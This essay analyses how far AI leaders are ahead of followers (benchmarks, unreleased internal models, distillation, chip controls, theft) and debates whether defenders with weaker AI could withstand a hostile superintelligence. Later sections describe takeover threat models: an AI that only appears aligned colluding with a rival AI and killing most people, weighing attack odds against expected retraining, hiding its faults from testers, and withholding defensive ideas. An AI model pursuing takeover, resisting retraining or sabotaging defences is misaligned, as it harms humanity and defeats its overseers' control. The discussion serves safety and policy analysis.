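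Old tests can also hide a gap. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so judging all models by one fixed set is a mistake. Once the leaders score nearly 100%, as they do on CAISI's mathematics tests, they have little room to pull further ahead. A follower then seems to catch up even if the leader is improving faster on harder problems.

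Letting a model use more tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes, can improve its score by more than the lag behind the leader. Lyptus Research found that GPT-5.3 Codex could complete hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that 3.4-fold increase would take about ten months. A defender with an older model might make up for some of its lag by letting the model use more tokens, if the older model also benefits from them.

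Lower prices help followers. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the same money, a defender could run DeepSeek's model about 45 times as often. AISI gave the models equal amounts of text to work with, so a comparison at equal cost might have shown a shorter lag.

Smaller testing choices also affect the results. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for mathematics, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The institutes also switched off some of the closed models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their hacking scores. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so for them the gap between a closed model that refuses to help and an open-weight model that agrees may be smaller than the tests suggest, or even reversed.

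It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing because the estimates use such different methods. In the 17-benchmark analysis, the lag was shortest around January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the lag in hacking has shrunk, though it compared GLM-5.2 only with models from before the jump in April. scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but would never catch up on Epoch AI's.

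### The gap among the top American developers

The leading open-weight models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, so the estimates above also give a rough idea of how far China is behind the United States. The companies closest behind an American leader are also American. In October, according to Mantell and Stewart, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 on Epoch AI's general index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166.

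Anthropic then took the lead on 9 November. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous record. OpenAI's lag that day was zero by the usual method, because no model had scored higher than GPT-6 Astra until then. This backward-looking measure can therefore be zero even when a capability gap has just opened.

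Another way to estimate these small lags is to measure how long the highest score on the index usually takes to rise by the same number of points. Epoch AI found that it had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, but it has risen faster recently. The best public model scored 159 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 six and a half months later, a rise of 15 points.

| Capability gap | At 14 points a year | At the pace of April to November 2026 |
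|---|---|---|
| 3 points (Google in October) | 2.6 months | 1.3 months |
| 5 points (OpenAI on 9 November) | 4.3 months | 2.2 months |

The faster pace probably makes the lags look too short, because the period ends with an unusually large jump. The lags are also estimates of how much progress a gap represents, and a company with a new model nearly ready could close the gap much sooner.

Small gaps on this index are hard to measure, though some are clear. Bogaart and colleagues report a 72% chance that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5, although the two models' rounded scores were the same in October. They report a 99% chance that Astra is more capable than Anthropic's older Fable 5.1, which scored three points lower.

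Google's recent releases show how quickly a lag can shrink. Gemini 3.8 Flash came out in early September and scored 157, a level OpenAI had passed in March. If this was the best model Google then offered, Google was about six months behind, no closer than the best Chinese companies. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon to the public on 13 October, it was three points below the top score. A leader counting on a six-month lead over Google would have lost most of it in about six weeks, and Google may already have had the better model internally in September.

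## Could the leader be further ahead than published comparisons show?

Published estimates of the lead mostly compare models that people outside the developer can use. A leader may have a better model in its own data centres, and enough chips to run far more copies than anyone else could. Its followers may also learn so much from its releases that they would fall further behind if it stopped releasing models. Any of these could make the real lead longer than four to eight months, though a single theft of the leader's model could make it much shorter.

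### Models that developers keep to themselves

Developers have sometimes had a model for months before the public could use it.

| Model | Developer had it | Public release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Early version, by November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| Mythos-level Claude | Early version in internal use, 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |

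The first two intervals come from Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, so OpenAI still had work to do on GPT-4 after pretraining ended. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the February date for Mythos Preview. The June date comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), which reported the release of Claude Fable 5.

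Measuring a lag from internal use instead of public release can change it considerably. By release date, DeepSeek's R1 was 4.3 months behind OpenAI's o1-preview. But OpenAI had an early version, known as Q*, by November 2023, 14 months before R1 came out. The early version was probably weaker than the finished model, so the real lag was between 4.3 and 14 months.

Followers have unreleased models too, so the correction works in both directions:

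real lag = published lag + months the leader held its model back − months the follower held its own back.

On ExploitBench, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was about four months behind Anthropic's Mythos Preview, measured between their announcements. The lag is 5.6 months if measured from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview, but it falls to 4.6 months if Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 for a month before announcing it. Outsiders rarely know how long a follower has had a model before announcing it. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that China quite possibly has very good models that it keeps private.

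The leader lets only a few outsiders use some of its AI's abilities. At first, Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists GPT 5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as two other models released only to approved users in 2026. Fable 5 was open to everyone and used the same underlying model as Mythos, but it passed certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Within weeks, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut off access for everyone.

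A defender who rents the leader's best public model still lags by however long the leader keeps each new model in-house, and lags further in any skill the leader withholds.

Buck, writing while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos, thought these delays had become short because competition pushes companies to release quickly. He guessed that, for his work on making AI safer, the private information inside an AI company was worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is not an estimate of the capability gap. He expected the delays to grow again if one company's AI sped up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, because that company would have less reason to release anything.

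By November 2026 there were signs of a larger gap. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. The sources are anonymous, but some of the unreleased models' abilities are public. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

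In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects the gap to widen in calendar time as well as in capability. He points out that a public release takes a lot of work that does nothing for AI research, such as building safeguards, dealing with lawyers and teaching the model to design slides. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first may decide this work is a waste of time. It may also fear that voters and governments will turn against it if each release threatens more jobs.

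If Anthropic and OpenAI are holding back equally good models, neither has gained on the other, but everyone who relies on public models has fallen further behind both.

### Equal models, unequal numbers

If two countries have equally good AI but one can run ten times as many copies, that country is stronger. Comparisons of models don't measure this advantage, because they give each model the same test.

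China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, then worked out how much heat the units could remove and so how much electricity the computers inside could use. From that and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site was running the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. This is about 7% (roughly 3% to 12%) of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

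Comparing two sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about an eighth of the world's total, and many companies and countries share the rest. But China doesn't control all of the chips it uses. ServerNews' Russian report *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, says Chinese users had remote access that year to foreign chips equal to about 1 million H100s. If both figures are right, foreign owners could switch off more than a third of China's AI computing power in a crisis.

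How much the extra copies help depends on the task. In the model of software flaws, they help an attacker most when the defender has missed many flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws and one round of searching has a 40% chance of finding each. If attacker and defender each do one round, the attacker finds an average of 24 flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker has enough computing power for 14 rounds, it finds nearly all 100 and can use the 60 that the defender missed. But if a single round finds 90% of the flaws, the extra rounds raise the number the attacker can use only from 9 to 10.

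Having fewer chips could also slow the defender's design work. In the drone case, if the design work took 12 months instead of 3, the required lead would fall from 15 months to 6. The measured lag between the two sides' models would not change.

### How much do followers learn from the leader?

In distillation, a follower trains its model on worked answers from the leader's model, which lets it skip some of the expensive work of discovering how to do a task. If followers rely heavily on distillation, the published lag partly measures how long they take to copy a released model, and it understates how far behind they would be if the leader released nothing.

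The most careful public attempt to estimate its effect is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). It examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

Some of the evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family on answers from its R1 model. The scores below are for competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Size is the number of parameters a model uses at a time.

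| Model | Size | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter distilled model kept about two-thirds of R1's scores at a fifth of the size, but the smallest model lost most of R1's mathematical ability. Distillation reduced the pretraining needed by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of a hundred or more on an easier mathematics test, so no single benchmark is a good guide to the savings. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers targeted.

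Distillation takes fairly little text. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have got 100 billion from conversations with Claude. But to reason well across many kinds of task, a model typically also needs large-scale reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error, and a follower has to do that on its own chips. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't remove it.

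At the pace of the image-recognition figures, a tenfold disadvantage translates very roughly into a lag of 22 months. If distillation lets a follower get three times as much out of its chips, the disadvantage shrinks to 3.3-fold and the lag to about 11 months. A leader that cut off distillation completely could therefore double its lead, though not immediately, because followers would keep what they had already learned. The measured lags are shorter than either figure, so this conversion probably overstates how many months the leader would gain.

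People disagree about how much Chinese companies owe to distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of accounts to collect millions of exchanges with Claude. The blogger ignacyr reports in *being second best in the agi race just got way cheaper* that the White House's science adviser later accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Fable 5, but published no proof. Moonshot replied that only 37 days separated the two releases, too few to train such a model. This is a convincing argument that the main training run did not use Fable 5's answers, but Moonshot could still have trained on a few billion tokens of them in a short final stage.

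*America's Open-Model Paradox*, from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, takes a middle position. It argues that distillation closes the last and most expensive part of a strong model's gap to the frontier, but that Chinese laboratories get that close through good researchers, substantial computing power and their own methods. Buck adds that because open-weight developers probably distilled a lot, their algorithms are further behind than their models' scores suggest.

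Followers also learn just from knowing that something works. After OpenAI released o1, several other companies built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. A leader that stopped releasing models would hide many of these clues too, though some would still spread through gossip and staff who change jobs. It would also give up sales that pay for its chips, unless it sold the results of its AI's work without giving customers the model.

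### Theft and leaks

A secret, unreleased model is more tempting to steal because it is better than any model a thief could rent. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that foreign adversaries will target internal models for this reason, and that the public and policymakers may know little about what is at risk.

Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead and a rival steals its best model. The lag drops to zero that day. If the rival can run the model but learns nothing that helps it build the next one, it will be six months behind after six months. If the stolen model is good at AI research, it will speed up the rival's own progress, and the rival may stay closer. The rival doesn't get the leader's chips in either case, so with a seventh of the leader's computing power, it could run about a seventh as many copies.

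The leader may not notice a theft, and could then start an attack in the belief that its opponents were still a year behind.

### Choices that lengthen or shorten the lag

Export controls on chips are the United States' main tool for slowing China's AI. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei. Another Epoch AI analysis found that Huawei would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output in 2028 even if it smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could make. Exports could close the gap faster than smuggling. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

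The controls have a large loophole, because American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the gap in computing power is likely to stay wide for two or three years. After that, the gap depends on smuggling, rented chips, future controls and how hard China pushes its own industry.

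Limits on distillation work faster but are easier to get around. Fable 5 passed suspected distillation requests to a weaker model, and Anthropic wants companies to share what they know about such attempts. Sequoia expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but not to stop state-backed actors. Withholding the model from everyone would be more effective, but it would also cut off defenders who have no frontier AI of their own, as happened when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

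Open-weight releases shorten the lag for every defender who can run the models. Anthropic thinks Chinese companies are starting to keep their best models proprietary. If so, the published lag of open-weight models could grow even while China catches up with the United States. Better security for model weights stops theft from suddenly erasing a lag, but doesn't lengthen the lag by itself.

Merging projects could suddenly lengthen the lead without any improvement in AI. The leading American developer's closest followers are also American. If the government combined them all into one project, its closest follower would probably be a Chinese company, and the lead would be a few months longer. The merged project would also have more chips, and no independent American laboratory with nearly equal AI would remain to resist it if its leaders or its AI tried to seize power.

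A leader can also give up some of its lead. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants a law that initially sets this wait at 60 to 90 days. Patel would also require that the public have access to the model for at least 90 days before it can help build its successor, which would limit how far an internal model could get ahead of public ones.

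If such a law applied only to American companies, a 90-day wait for each of two generations of models could delay them by up to six months, which is most of their measured lead over China. They would lose less time if they could do other useful work while they waited.

### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States should try to lengthen its lead over China to between 12 and 24 months. It describes two scenarios. In the first, American policymakers have closed the loopholes in chip controls and disrupted distillation. When an American company releases a model that is as big an advance as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the second, policymakers have done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China may even be stronger overall, because its army, police and industry have adopted AI faster.

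Anthropic expects chips to matter more as AI takes over AI research, since a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. It also thinks some military uses of a new model could be deployed within weeks. This is plausible for finding software flaws or coordinating drones that an army already has, but not for weapons that need new factories.

The argument is partly about safety. When rivals are close, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. With a long lead, American companies could be more careful, and the American government would have more bargaining power in talks with Beijing. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so the policies it supports would also help its business.

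Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied to Amodei's November essay in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Anthropic could answer that if China refuses, even a year is better than nothing. Lifland partly agrees. If talks failed, he would want the United States to go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and to try to slow China down as well.

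Anthropic wants democracies to use the time a lead would give them to set rules, and says nothing about conquest. But a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough for some decisive technologies, such as the invented drone, which needed a lead of 15 months. A Chinese planner who read the first scenario would have no guarantee that the United States would use such a lead only to set rules.

### Would a growing lead invite sabotage?

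In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would try to stop such a lead from growing. A state that expects to lose everything, either to a rival's superintelligence or to one that has escaped control, has a strong motive to sabotage the project first. It could start by spying and covertly corrupting a training run, then disable a data centre's power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

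Sabotage would work by delaying the leader. If a leader is 18 months ahead and two attacks each set it back six months, its lead falls to six months even if the follower's AI has not improved. Sabotage might be easier than catching up for a country short of chips.

Anthropic argues that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression, partly because AI would make American networks much harder to break into. That may well be true once the lead exists. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a danger that comes earlier, while the rival can still try to prevent the lead. Chip controls widen a lead over years, which leaves a lot of time for sabotage, whereas a sudden jump in an AI's ability to do research might leave almost none.

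A rival would also have to know what to attack, and when. Data centres are easy to find, and Cottier and Bye could tell which of Huawei's buildings were running because their cooling fans looked blurred in satellite images. But such images cannot show how capable the models inside are, and outsiders learned of Mythos Preview's test results six weeks after Anthropic began using it. A rival that relied on public information might therefore attack too late, and a frightened one might rush to attack a project that was no threat to it.

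Physical attacks might also achieve less than they seem to. Colossus 2, the largest site, has only about one-twentieth of the world's AI computing power. Destroying it could ruin a training run and badly hurt the company using it, but holding back the whole country would require attacks on many sites, which a nuclear-armed government would probably treat as war. Hidden attacks on training runs carry less risk of war, but better computer security makes them harder. A leader that fears sabotage also has another reason to keep its best models secret, which would make published comparisons a less reliable guide to its lead.

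## Can defenders hold out with slightly weaker AI?

Most AI leads measured in 2026 are a few months long. The most direct debate about whether defenders could withstand an opponent that far ahead took place in July 2025, when Buterin criticised the ending of *AI 2027* and Kokotajlo, Davidson and others replied.

*AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose competitors are 3 to 9 months behind. By the end of 2027 OpenBrain has a superintelligence that only appears to share its developers' aims. In the ending that Buterin criticised, this AI makes a deal with its main Chinese counterpart, built by DeepCent, and their joint successor, Consensus-1, takes over. Consensus-1 spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

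### Buterin's case for the defenders

Buterin expects superhuman AI to take longer than the scenario assumes, but he accepts its dates for the sake of argument. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, germ-killing lamps and air filters by then. He admits that nobody could install these so quickly in today's world, but thinks a scenario that assumes factories can be built that fast should assume the same of these defenses.

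This is a good objection to any scenario in which only the attacker speeds up, but it doesn't show that the two jobs would take equally long. A filter is much simpler than a factory, but filters have to go into buildings whose owners may not want them, while an AI that builds on empty prairie needs nobody's permission.

Buterin doesn't think the defences have to be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk an attack that would probably fail at least in part. Suppose the AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 80 and a failed attack at 0. It gains by attacking only if its chance of complete success is above 80%. But if it expects humans to retrain it soon, its present position may be worth only 20 to it, so a 21% chance is enough. Partial defences are therefore a much better deterrent when the AI expects to keep its position.

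He names three conditions that the defence depends on:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 does not control all of them.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack everyone else's defences and disable them immediately.
- Consensus-1 does not control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

Buterin thinks governments might keep local control by combining local and open-source technology, or lose it by all coming to depend on one supplier, such as the American software company Palantir. He is more optimistic than most specialists about defending against hacking, because he thinks programmers with good AI could find the flaws in their own code before releasing it.

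He wants people to resist persuasion with the help of AI that runs on their own devices and is loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have a slightly weaker AI to analyse what the persuader was saying. He doubts that everyone could have such an assistant in time. But equipping politicians, civil servants and some programmers might be enough if the important decisions all fall within one election cycle.

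Buterin concludes that a race to build a single dominant AI may make people less safe, because nobody could resist if that AI turned out to be hostile. He also accepts that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, which could happen after a sudden jump like the one he had described to 80,000 Hours.

### Three months or six?

Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. He thought a rival company with a trustworthy superintelligence could foil any particular method of attack, including biological weapons, and could deploy countermeasures quickly enough. He also thought real events would be messier than his scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept simple, and might look more like a war than a single strike.

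But he didn't expect such a rival to exist by then. In his picture of 2028, the leading companies buy their competitors, form partnerships with them or drive them out of business, and the American projects probably merge. Medicine still cures cancer, but nearly all the new technology comes from AIs that work for OpenBrain or DeepCent. If those AIs are hostile, they can withhold any technology that would stop them.

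Even if a rival survived, Kokotajlo thought a six-month lead was probably too big. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was rapidly improving itself. At least one of them would also need an AI it could trust, and he expected that making one would set a company back by more than three months.

These delays add up. The table assumes that the leader skips the extra work, as OpenBrain in effect does. The table's figures for that work are only examples.

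| Lag in capability | Extra work to make the AI trustworthy | Lag in trustworthy AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |

The second row already exceeds the six months that Kokotajlo considers too many. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, he has since said explicitly that the work would take much longer than three months, probably more than a year. A clever AI could hide its faults until it no longer needed to, so developers could not simply test for them. They might also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and repeat a training run with a different design. A company could then match the leader in capability and still be a year behind in AI it could trust, unless it had done much of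 the work beforehand or could use somebody else's.

Davidson did not think a six-month lead would matter much, because he expected that building physical infrastructure would take years, and so would an AI takeover. If he is right, the world would be much safer even if only one laboratory learned to make its AI trustworthy. He saw this as a reason not to merge all American AI projects into one.

The scenario's own dates support him. OpenBrain has superintelligence by the end of 2027, and the attack comes about 30 months later. A company six months behind would reach the same level by mid-2028 and have two years to build defences. Even a company 18 months behind in trustworthy AI would have a year. A six-month lag would decide the outcome only if OpenBrain's AI used the time to absorb, sabotage or outlaw its rivals, which is roughly what Kokotajlo expects.

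In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he adds a motive for attacking. If all the leading AI companies are in one country, that country may be able to destroy its competitors, and it knows they will catch up if it waits. It is most tempted to attack when its lead is large enough for the attack to succeed but likely to shrink.

By these judgements, the gaps of late 2026 are uncomfortable but not hopeless. The leading American developers were about one to four months apart in the autumn, close to the gap that would make Kokotajlo more hopeful. In August he told the law and security publication Lawfare that American companies were about six months ahead of China. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a member of his team wrote that a gap of a few months could be fatal. Nobody in these exchanges calculated the three-month or six-month figure, so they are best read as the intuitions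 of people who have long thought about takeoff.

How large a lead is decisive also depends on how fast takeoff is. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that getting from fully automated AI research to superintelligence might take a few months to a year. He guessed that ten times as much computing power would make this about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much would make it ten times as fast. At the tenfold speed, a 12-month takeoff would last about five weeks, and a follower six months behind would not have started when the leader finished.

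Davidson worries about much shorter delays in that situation. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), he considers a treaty under which many countries stockpile chips and good software but agree not to let AI improve itself rapidly. He thought that if a country broke the treaty, taking several days to detect it could be too slow. This is consistent with his view that six months "seems fine", because days could matter for stopping an AI from becoming superintelligent even if that AI would still need years to conquer the world.

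### Plans that the weaker AI would miss

Kokotajlo feared that the stronger AI would think of a strategy the defenders had not thought of. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar objection to Buterin's approach of examining biological weapons, hacking and persuasion in turn and finding a defence against each. Demski argued that a superintelligence would probably choose a method better than any that people can now describe.

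Demski is right that Buterin cannot rule out unknown methods of attack by answering known ones. But some defences work against many attacks, including some that nobody has thought of. A shelter with its own air supply protects the people inside from airborne threats, whoever designed them. Buterin calls this approach armouring the sheep, as opposed to hunting down the wolves.

Kokotajlo agreed that armour is better where it is possible. But societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they can't make everyone impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the best protection is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any time are trustworthy. Less powerful ones could perhaps be untrustworthy without causing disaster.

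An attacker can also study the defences first. In the same discussion, a commenter called Viliam described how an AI might get around air filters. It could discourage people from preparing, design a virus that common filters don't stop, and list everyone with better protection so it could kill them in some other way. It could poison the water and send out drones at the same time. Viliam argued that if a person can come up with this in a few minutes, air filters would hardly stop a superintelligence.

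The plan's weakness is that the AI would have to stockpile several kinds of weapon and collect information on millions of people without anyone noticing. This might be easy if it ran all the factories and surveillance. But an independent company or country with AI six months older would have a fair chance of spotting some of this activity, even if its AI could never have invented the plan.

Kokotajlo compared the situation to a card game in which the hostile AI is the better player and has the better hand. When an AI first becomes superintelligent, humans still have the armies, factories and power stations, so the AI starts with a poor hand, though it is a much better player. By 2030 in the scenario, humans have handed most of these over. Whether defenders can hold out with slightly weaker AI may therefore depend a good deal on how much of the world the stronger AI already runs when they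 realise it is hostile.

### Surviving an attack and losing the war

Kokotajlo agreed that defences like Buterin's could prevent a knockout blow, but he distinguished this from winning. Even if France makes its electricity grid and computer networks impossible for a superintelligence to hack, France still has to defeat the army of Consensus-1, which has been mass-producing robots and drones in the United States and China.

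France's main problem here is its size, which equally good AI would not solve. Suppose the opposing side has 20 times as many robot factories, and each side's robot production doubles every year. France is then more than four years behind in production. If production doubles every three months, France is still 13 months behind. A six-month lag in AI would make its position worse. The example leaves out France's nuclear weapons, which might deter an invasion that its army could not stop.

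Lukas Finnveden, who studies the risk of AI takeover, pointed out that Buterin would have to answer that no single AI commands the American and Chinese armies. He doubted that local police forces with their own AI could match a national military. He thought it more promising to divide the military itself. A government might well buy AI from several companies, so that different units depended on different systems.

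Kokotajlo replied that the United States could build up its forces this way but wouldn't, because it would lose time in the race against China and its leaders would by then have believed for years that OpenBrain's AI was safe. He added that the AI would be better than any human at politics and would use this skill to get the arrangement it wanted. His first two reasons apply even to an AI with no special talent for persuasion. But governments often buy from several suppliers for reasons such as price and reliability, so some division could happen without anyone suspecting the AI.

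### Defences that nobody builds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, objected that people rarely build defences in advance. He gave the example of delusions that some users develop after long conversations with chatbots. If defensive AI tends to stay ahead of harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of these delusions, and why did nobody build it first? He added that even after Covid-19, governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences.

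His examples show that having the technology for a defence is not enough, but people do sometimes prepare. Anthropic, for example, gave software maintainers early access to Mythos Preview. Companies have an obvious reason to fix software they depend on, but it is less clear who would pay to protect everyone against an AI that most people considered friendly.

Even a society that wants defences may get bad ones if it relies on AIs that are trying to take over to design them. Demski pointed out that in the scenario, all the best AIs belong to one coalition. If a technology would block their takeover, they could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

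Davidson suggested a way to test whether OpenBrain's AI was holding back good ideas for defense. The staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts to write their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the staff could train it to stop. Davidson thought the company was unlikely to go to this much trouble, and he was unsure how much the test would help.

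Kokotajlo answered by comparing a hostile AI to OpenAI. Outside experts could easily list ten reforms that would stop the company's leaders from gaining too much power, and OpenAI might well be doing none of them. Yet people don't treat this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about which reforms are needed. A hostile AI could likewise fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

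Finnveden thought the comparison was too pessimistic, because a company has far more power over its own AI than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed for a company where all the staff distrusted their AI, but he had been imagining one where the leaders trusted it and only a few junior employees were worried.

Davidson's test would also get harder to run as the AI improved, since human experts might no longer be able to produce a list worth comparing with the AI's. An independent AI could write the second list instead, even if it was weaker than the leader's. One six months behind would probably still think of most of the obvious defences, and a hostile AI would have trouble explaining why it had overlooked them.

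### Copying the attacker's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) describes a more general reason to think that defenders could hold out. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with harmful goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence means resources that people can later use for whatever they turn out to want, such as money, computing power and land.

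Suppose that harmful AIs start with 1% of the world's resources, and that humans have the other 99% and loyal AI that is just as capable. If the harmful AIs get rich by building robot factories or settle other planets, the humans can do the same. The humans should end up with about 99% of the future by copying, or "stealing," whatever works.

The name comes from a proof about games such as Hex, in which two players take turns and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use that strategy. Both would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

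The proof's guarantee applies to the player who moves first. A defender that lags behind is in the second player's position, so the comparison with games is less reassuring than the name might suggest.

A simple calculation shows how much of their share of the world's resources defenders could lose by copying a new technology late. Suppose an attacker starts with 10% of the world's resources and finds a way to make its resources grow rapidly. The defenders have the other 90%, which does not grow until they copy the method. After that, both sides grow at the same rate, so their shares stay fixed.

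| Delay before defenders copy | Attacker's final share if resources double every 12 months | Attacker's final share if they double every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 3 months | 12% | 24% |
| 6 months | 14% | 47% |
| 12 months | 18% | 88% |

With a six-month delay, the defenders lose only a few percent of the world's resources if growth is slow, but more than a third if it is fast. In the fast case, they never regain that share by copying alone. These figures assume that the attacker only grows and does nothing to stop the defenders from copying it.

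Christiano listed several ways the assumption could fail even without a delay. Developers may find it easier to build an AI that pursues something they can readily check, such as profit, than one that pursues what people really value. Institutions have the same problem, and groups with simple goals can coordinate more easily. An AI with simple goals might then grow faster than one that serves human interests.

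Humans also need to survive in good enough condition to decide what to do with their share. An AI that doesn't need clean air or food could use methods that humans can't copy. Persuasion is another exception, because it might change what people want without taking any of their property. Threats are also an exception, because the argument works best when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, and an AI that cares little about a nuclear war could gain by threatening to start one.

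Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, also objected that humans may not understand a complex or subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that respects its users' mistaken wishes will do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano replied that the users would not need to choose the strategy, because they could tell their AI to gain flexible influence and leave them in control of that influence. He argued that their AI would know as much as the hostile AIs about which resources were worth having.

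This reply relies heavily on the AI's loyalty to make up for human ignorance, since people who can't follow the strategy can't easily check whom it benefits. Christiano himself worried that people would hand their resources to an untrustworthy AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, in which case they would lose their share without being attacked.

He meant strategy-stealing as an assumption for the sake of argument and did not claim that it was always true. Wei Dai thought that if it was false, people should work on something else, such as trying to coordinate the world's governments or to get far enough ahead to stop hostile AIs from appearing.

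### Whose side would the defenders' AI be on?

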